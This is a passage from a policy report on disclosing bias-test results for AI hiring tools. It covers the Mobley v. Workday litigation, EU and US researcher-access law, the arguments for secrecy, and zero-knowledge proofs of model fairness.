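These commitments would be voluntary, and US law offers researchers only partial protection. In 2020 a federal court ruled that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination with fictitious accounts would not violate the main computer hacking law merely by breaking the sites' terms of service. The sites could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for people studying bias in generative AI, partly because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' terms and account controls rather than from copyright law.

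The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms, but not from AI developers. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include discrimination. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

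LinkedIn is on the Commission's list of very large platforms, so a researcher could ask how it recommends jobs to women and men. The law does not cover screening software that an employer runs on its own careers page. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

Someone who sues can obtain more information through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The leading case on AI hiring tools shows the reach and limits of discovery.

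### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

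Workday replied that it only supplied software. Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley rewrite it. That July she dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and had discriminated on purpose, but let his disparate impact claims proceed. She found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday's tools and, given the number and timing of the rejections and his allegations about biased training data, that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

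In May 2025 Judge Lin let other people aged 40 or over join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it didn't recommend anyone, so nobody could belong to a group of people denied recommendations. The judge was unpersuaded, partly because the company's website advertised "job recommendations". At that stage Mobley needed only plausible allegations, not evidence that older applicants scored worse. In July 2025 she extended the group to people assessed with AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before.

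The plaintiffs were slow to seek evidence. In January 2026 Judge Lin said there were signs that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In an order published by Justia, the court said the lawyers appeared to have left whole volumes of documents unread for months. They had asked for Workday's bias tests and customer data, then failed to file the further arguments that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler had requested.

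Judge Beeler denied both requests on May 29, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she considered the tests protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer about legal advice confidential. Workday said that its lawyers had selected the test data, that the tests were for legal advice and not business, and that it hadn't submitted the data to a regulator. The company had published an "AI Fact Sheet" saying it tested for bias, but Judge Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Workday can therefore tell customers that it tests its tools while keeping the results from people who say the tools harmed them.

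The plaintiffs had argued that test data are facts, which privilege normally doesn't cover. Judge Beeler answered that the lawyers' choice of data could reveal their thinking. Favro, in *AI Governance*, calls this a striking development. Favro also notes that the judge thought the tests had some value as evidence, though they were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact.

The records of real applicants would be better evidence, but Judge Beeler found that Workday didn't control them. Customers own their data under Workday's standard contract, as CDF Labor Law (2026) points out, and they can go to court to stop Workday from disclosing it. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed employers, some told them to get the data from Workday instead. Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this between themselves.

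She did order Workday to hand over documents about its own workforce, including the reports that large employers file with the government on their employees' race and sex. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so these documents could show what it knew about disparities.

The plaintiffs had more success on questions of law that summer. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on June 22 Judge Lin let them proceed under California law, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the tools could screen out people with health problems by using indirect signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. In July she refused to let Workday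 bring an early appeal against a ruling that the federal age law allows disparate-impact claims by job applicants.

On September 14 the plaintiffs in the Workday case asked Judge Lin to let them sue on behalf of all affected applicants. According to a Workday witness the plaintiffs cited, employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, relaying a Reuters report).

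Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of those people, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery don't contain it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

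Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference. Only about 8% of applications through Workday's software led to an offer in 2024, so most people would report rejection or silence with or without the features. It would be more useful to know whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants was larger at the 112 employers.

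The lack of evidence that applicants were scored is a better argument for Workday, but it also shows how little an applicant can find out. After nearly four years, the public record contains no selection rates by race, age, sex or disability for any of the three features. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. Judge Lin will hear both November motions on March 9, 2027.

### Trade secrets, gaming and security

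Developers often argue that disclosing how a model works would let competitors copy it, which would reduce its value and give companies less reason to build good models. This argument is convincing for code, parameters and training methods but much less so for fairness results, because competitors can't rebuild a screening tool from its impact ratios.

A developer could reply that a serious audit needs more than ratios. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through a remote interface or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, so that the model stays under the developer's control. Auditors could also owe the same kind of confidentiality as financial auditors. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Remote access is the least settled of these ideas because some seemingly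 harmless measurements would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. But auditors may be a smaller risk than employees, whom rival AI companies regularly try to recruit.

One argument for secrecy is that people who know how a tool scores them can game it, for example by copying keywords from the job posting into a CV. If enough people do this, the scores become useless and honest applicants lose out. Rudin replies that a well-designed model would reward real improvement, but some useful signals are easy to fake. The risk of gaming is a reason to withhold the scoring criteria but not the error rates, because knowing that a tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified women doesn't help an applicant get past it.

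Developers can game tests too, which is a reason to hide some test questions from them and then publish the results.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy with general-purpose models, because someone who stole the parameters could remove the safeguards. A list of prompts that reliably produce racist abuse could also help people who want to produce it. A developer can publish the failure rate and give the prompts only to trusted researchers. The public must then rely on those researchers, which is better than relying on the developer alone.

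### Privacy and missing demographic data

To compare groups, a developer has to know who belongs to them. Many people don't want an employer or a bank to record their religion, ethnicity or health, and a company that holds this information can leak or misuse it. Some developers conclude that they can't responsibly test for bias. The law sometimes limits data collection too. US lenders, for instance, generally may not ask credit card applicants about their race, so testers often estimate it from names and addresses.

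Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act was meant to resolve this conflict. It let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if they could not do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They had to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, delete it once they had corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. The 2026 amendments extended the permission to deployers and to other kinds of system.

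Developers in the EU therefore have a weaker excuse than before, but they still need people to provide the information. Job applicants may reasonably refuse to tell an employer about a disability, and those who do tell may differ from those who don't. The special restrictions never covered sex or age, which ordinary data protection rules govern.

Privacy is a poor reason to withhold results that already exist. Totals for large groups reveal almost nothing about individuals, and a publisher can merge or suppress the smallest groups. The journalists who received only totals from Amsterdam had to trust the city's calculations, but they learned much more than they would have from a refusal. Name-swapping tests can avoid the privacy problem by using invented applicants.

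### Legal liability and political cost

When a company tests its tool and finds a bias, it creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court, which it could have avoided by not testing. If courts can always obtain the results, the law may discourage the tests that would help companies fix their products.

One reply is that a company is liable for the discrimination, not for the test, so a company that doesn't test risks larger claims as more people are harmed. California has also given employers a reason to test by letting courts count a failure to do so against them. But a company that thinks nobody will sue may still prefer not to know whether its system discriminates.

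The ruling on Workday's tests gives companies another option, testing under legal privilege. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing, and Favro recommends restricting access to the lawyers and the technical experts who work under them. This may encourage some testing that would not otherwise happen, but a serious drawback is that it gives companies a reason to keep the findings from the engineers who could correct the tool and the regulator that could check it. Workday's privilege claim succeeded partly because the company said it had not used the tests for business purposes or given the data to a regulator.

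Publishing can also carry political risks. A developer that reports bias against Black applicants may face criticism from civil rights groups, and if it corrects the bias, the federal government may accuse it of ideological engineering. A developer can avoid both by saying nothing. One model designer told Reuel and colleagues that their company played bias down in the current climate. At a particular company, quiet work on fairness may do more good than a publicised effort that politicians shut down, but outsiders cannot distinguish a company that is working quietly from one that has stopped.

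### Whether the public could use the information

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside a system is not enough to hold anyone accountable for it. People may not understand what they see, or may have no power to act on it. Transparency can also put the burden on individuals to find and correct problems that institutions should deal with. An organisation can hide important facts by releasing so much material that readers can't find them.

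Ananny and Crawford wanted people to examine the whole arrangement of software, companies and users, and to ask who could change it. They weren't defending secrecy, though a company might conclude that publishing is pointless because few job applicants can act on an impact ratio.

Others can also interpret the figures for applicants. Journalists analysed the COMPAS scores, and academics found the random test data in New York's hiring audits. The objection is a good reason to publish results in a usable form and to give some authority the power to respond, but it does not justify withholding them from people who can use them.

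### Confidential reports and protected self-tests

Giving results only to a regulator would meet most objections about trade secrets, security and privacy. A regulator can also compel answers, as New York's did in the Apple Card inquiry. But everyone else then depends on the regulator's willingness to act.

A regulator's willingness to investigate can disappear quickly. In September 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close all investigations of disparate-impact claims. One claim came from Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who said the company's quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this affected women more than men. Cross sued the agency, but a federal judge dismissed the case that November, ruling that she lacked standing to challenge its decision. She could still sue Amazon, as Maatman and colleagues note, but she would have to gather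 the evidence herself. A confidential report to an agency that has stopped investigating would not help someone in her position. Publishing at least a summary would let others take up the problem.

Lawmakers could also protect companies that test themselves, as US credit law already does to a limited extent. Under Regulation B, a lender can keep the results of a voluntary self-test confidential if it takes appropriate corrective action when the test shows it probably broke the law. Attorney-client privilege does not require corrective action, so the credit rule does more for borrowers.

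The credit rule protects only tests that create new information, such as sending trained testers with similar financial profiles to a bank. It doesn't cover an analysis of existing loan applications, which is often the best way to find disparate impact. The lender also loses the protection if it voluntarily discloses the results to the public or a government agency. A better rule might protect a company for a fixed period while it corrects a bias, if it then publishes what it found. Applicants harmed during that period would still need a way to get compensation, or the company could escape liability to them by publishing a report.

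### Proving that a hidden model is fair

Cryptography might let a developer prove something about a model without showing anyone the model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces another party that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be that the model's selection rates for women and men differ by less than two percentage points on a particular dataset.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model. The string doesn't reveal the model, but the developer can't later substitute a different model without being caught. The developer then runs the fairness calculation and produces a proof that it followed the correct steps on the committed model. Anyone with the proof can check it. Similar proofs can accompany individual decisions to show that they came from the same model.

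*FairProof* (2024) lets a model's owner issue fairness certificates that anyone can verify, and has worked in experiments with small neural networks and data in tables. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, a system that accepts any model that compares a score with a threshold. The developer commits to the model and a dataset, adjusts the model's decisions until they meet a chosen fairness measure on that dataset, and proves the result.

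*FairZK* (2025) calculates a measure of fairness from the model's parameters and aggregate information about the inputs, without using a specific dataset. This is much faster than proving every prediction separately. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. That model is large for this field, but even the small Gemma-2-2B model that Zollo and colleagues used to summarise CVs has about 2 billion parameters.

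A valid proof would show that the hidden model meets the stated condition, which a company's own statement can't do. It would also stop a developer from testing one model and selling another, provided someone checks the proofs attached to real decisions. It wouldn't show that the condition is the right one, so a developer could still choose a measure that makes its model look good.

The data are the other weak point. Suppose a tool penalises career breaks, and its developer proves that it selects women and men equally often on a dataset in which hardly anyone has taken a break. The proof would be valid, but the tool could still reject far more women than men when an employer used it. *FairZK* doesn't need such a dataset, but its result depends on accurate aggregate information.

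An independent body could reduce this problem by choosing the dataset after the developer has committed to the model. It would need realistic job applications labelled by race, sex, age and disability, data that the plaintiffs in the Workday case have struggled to get.
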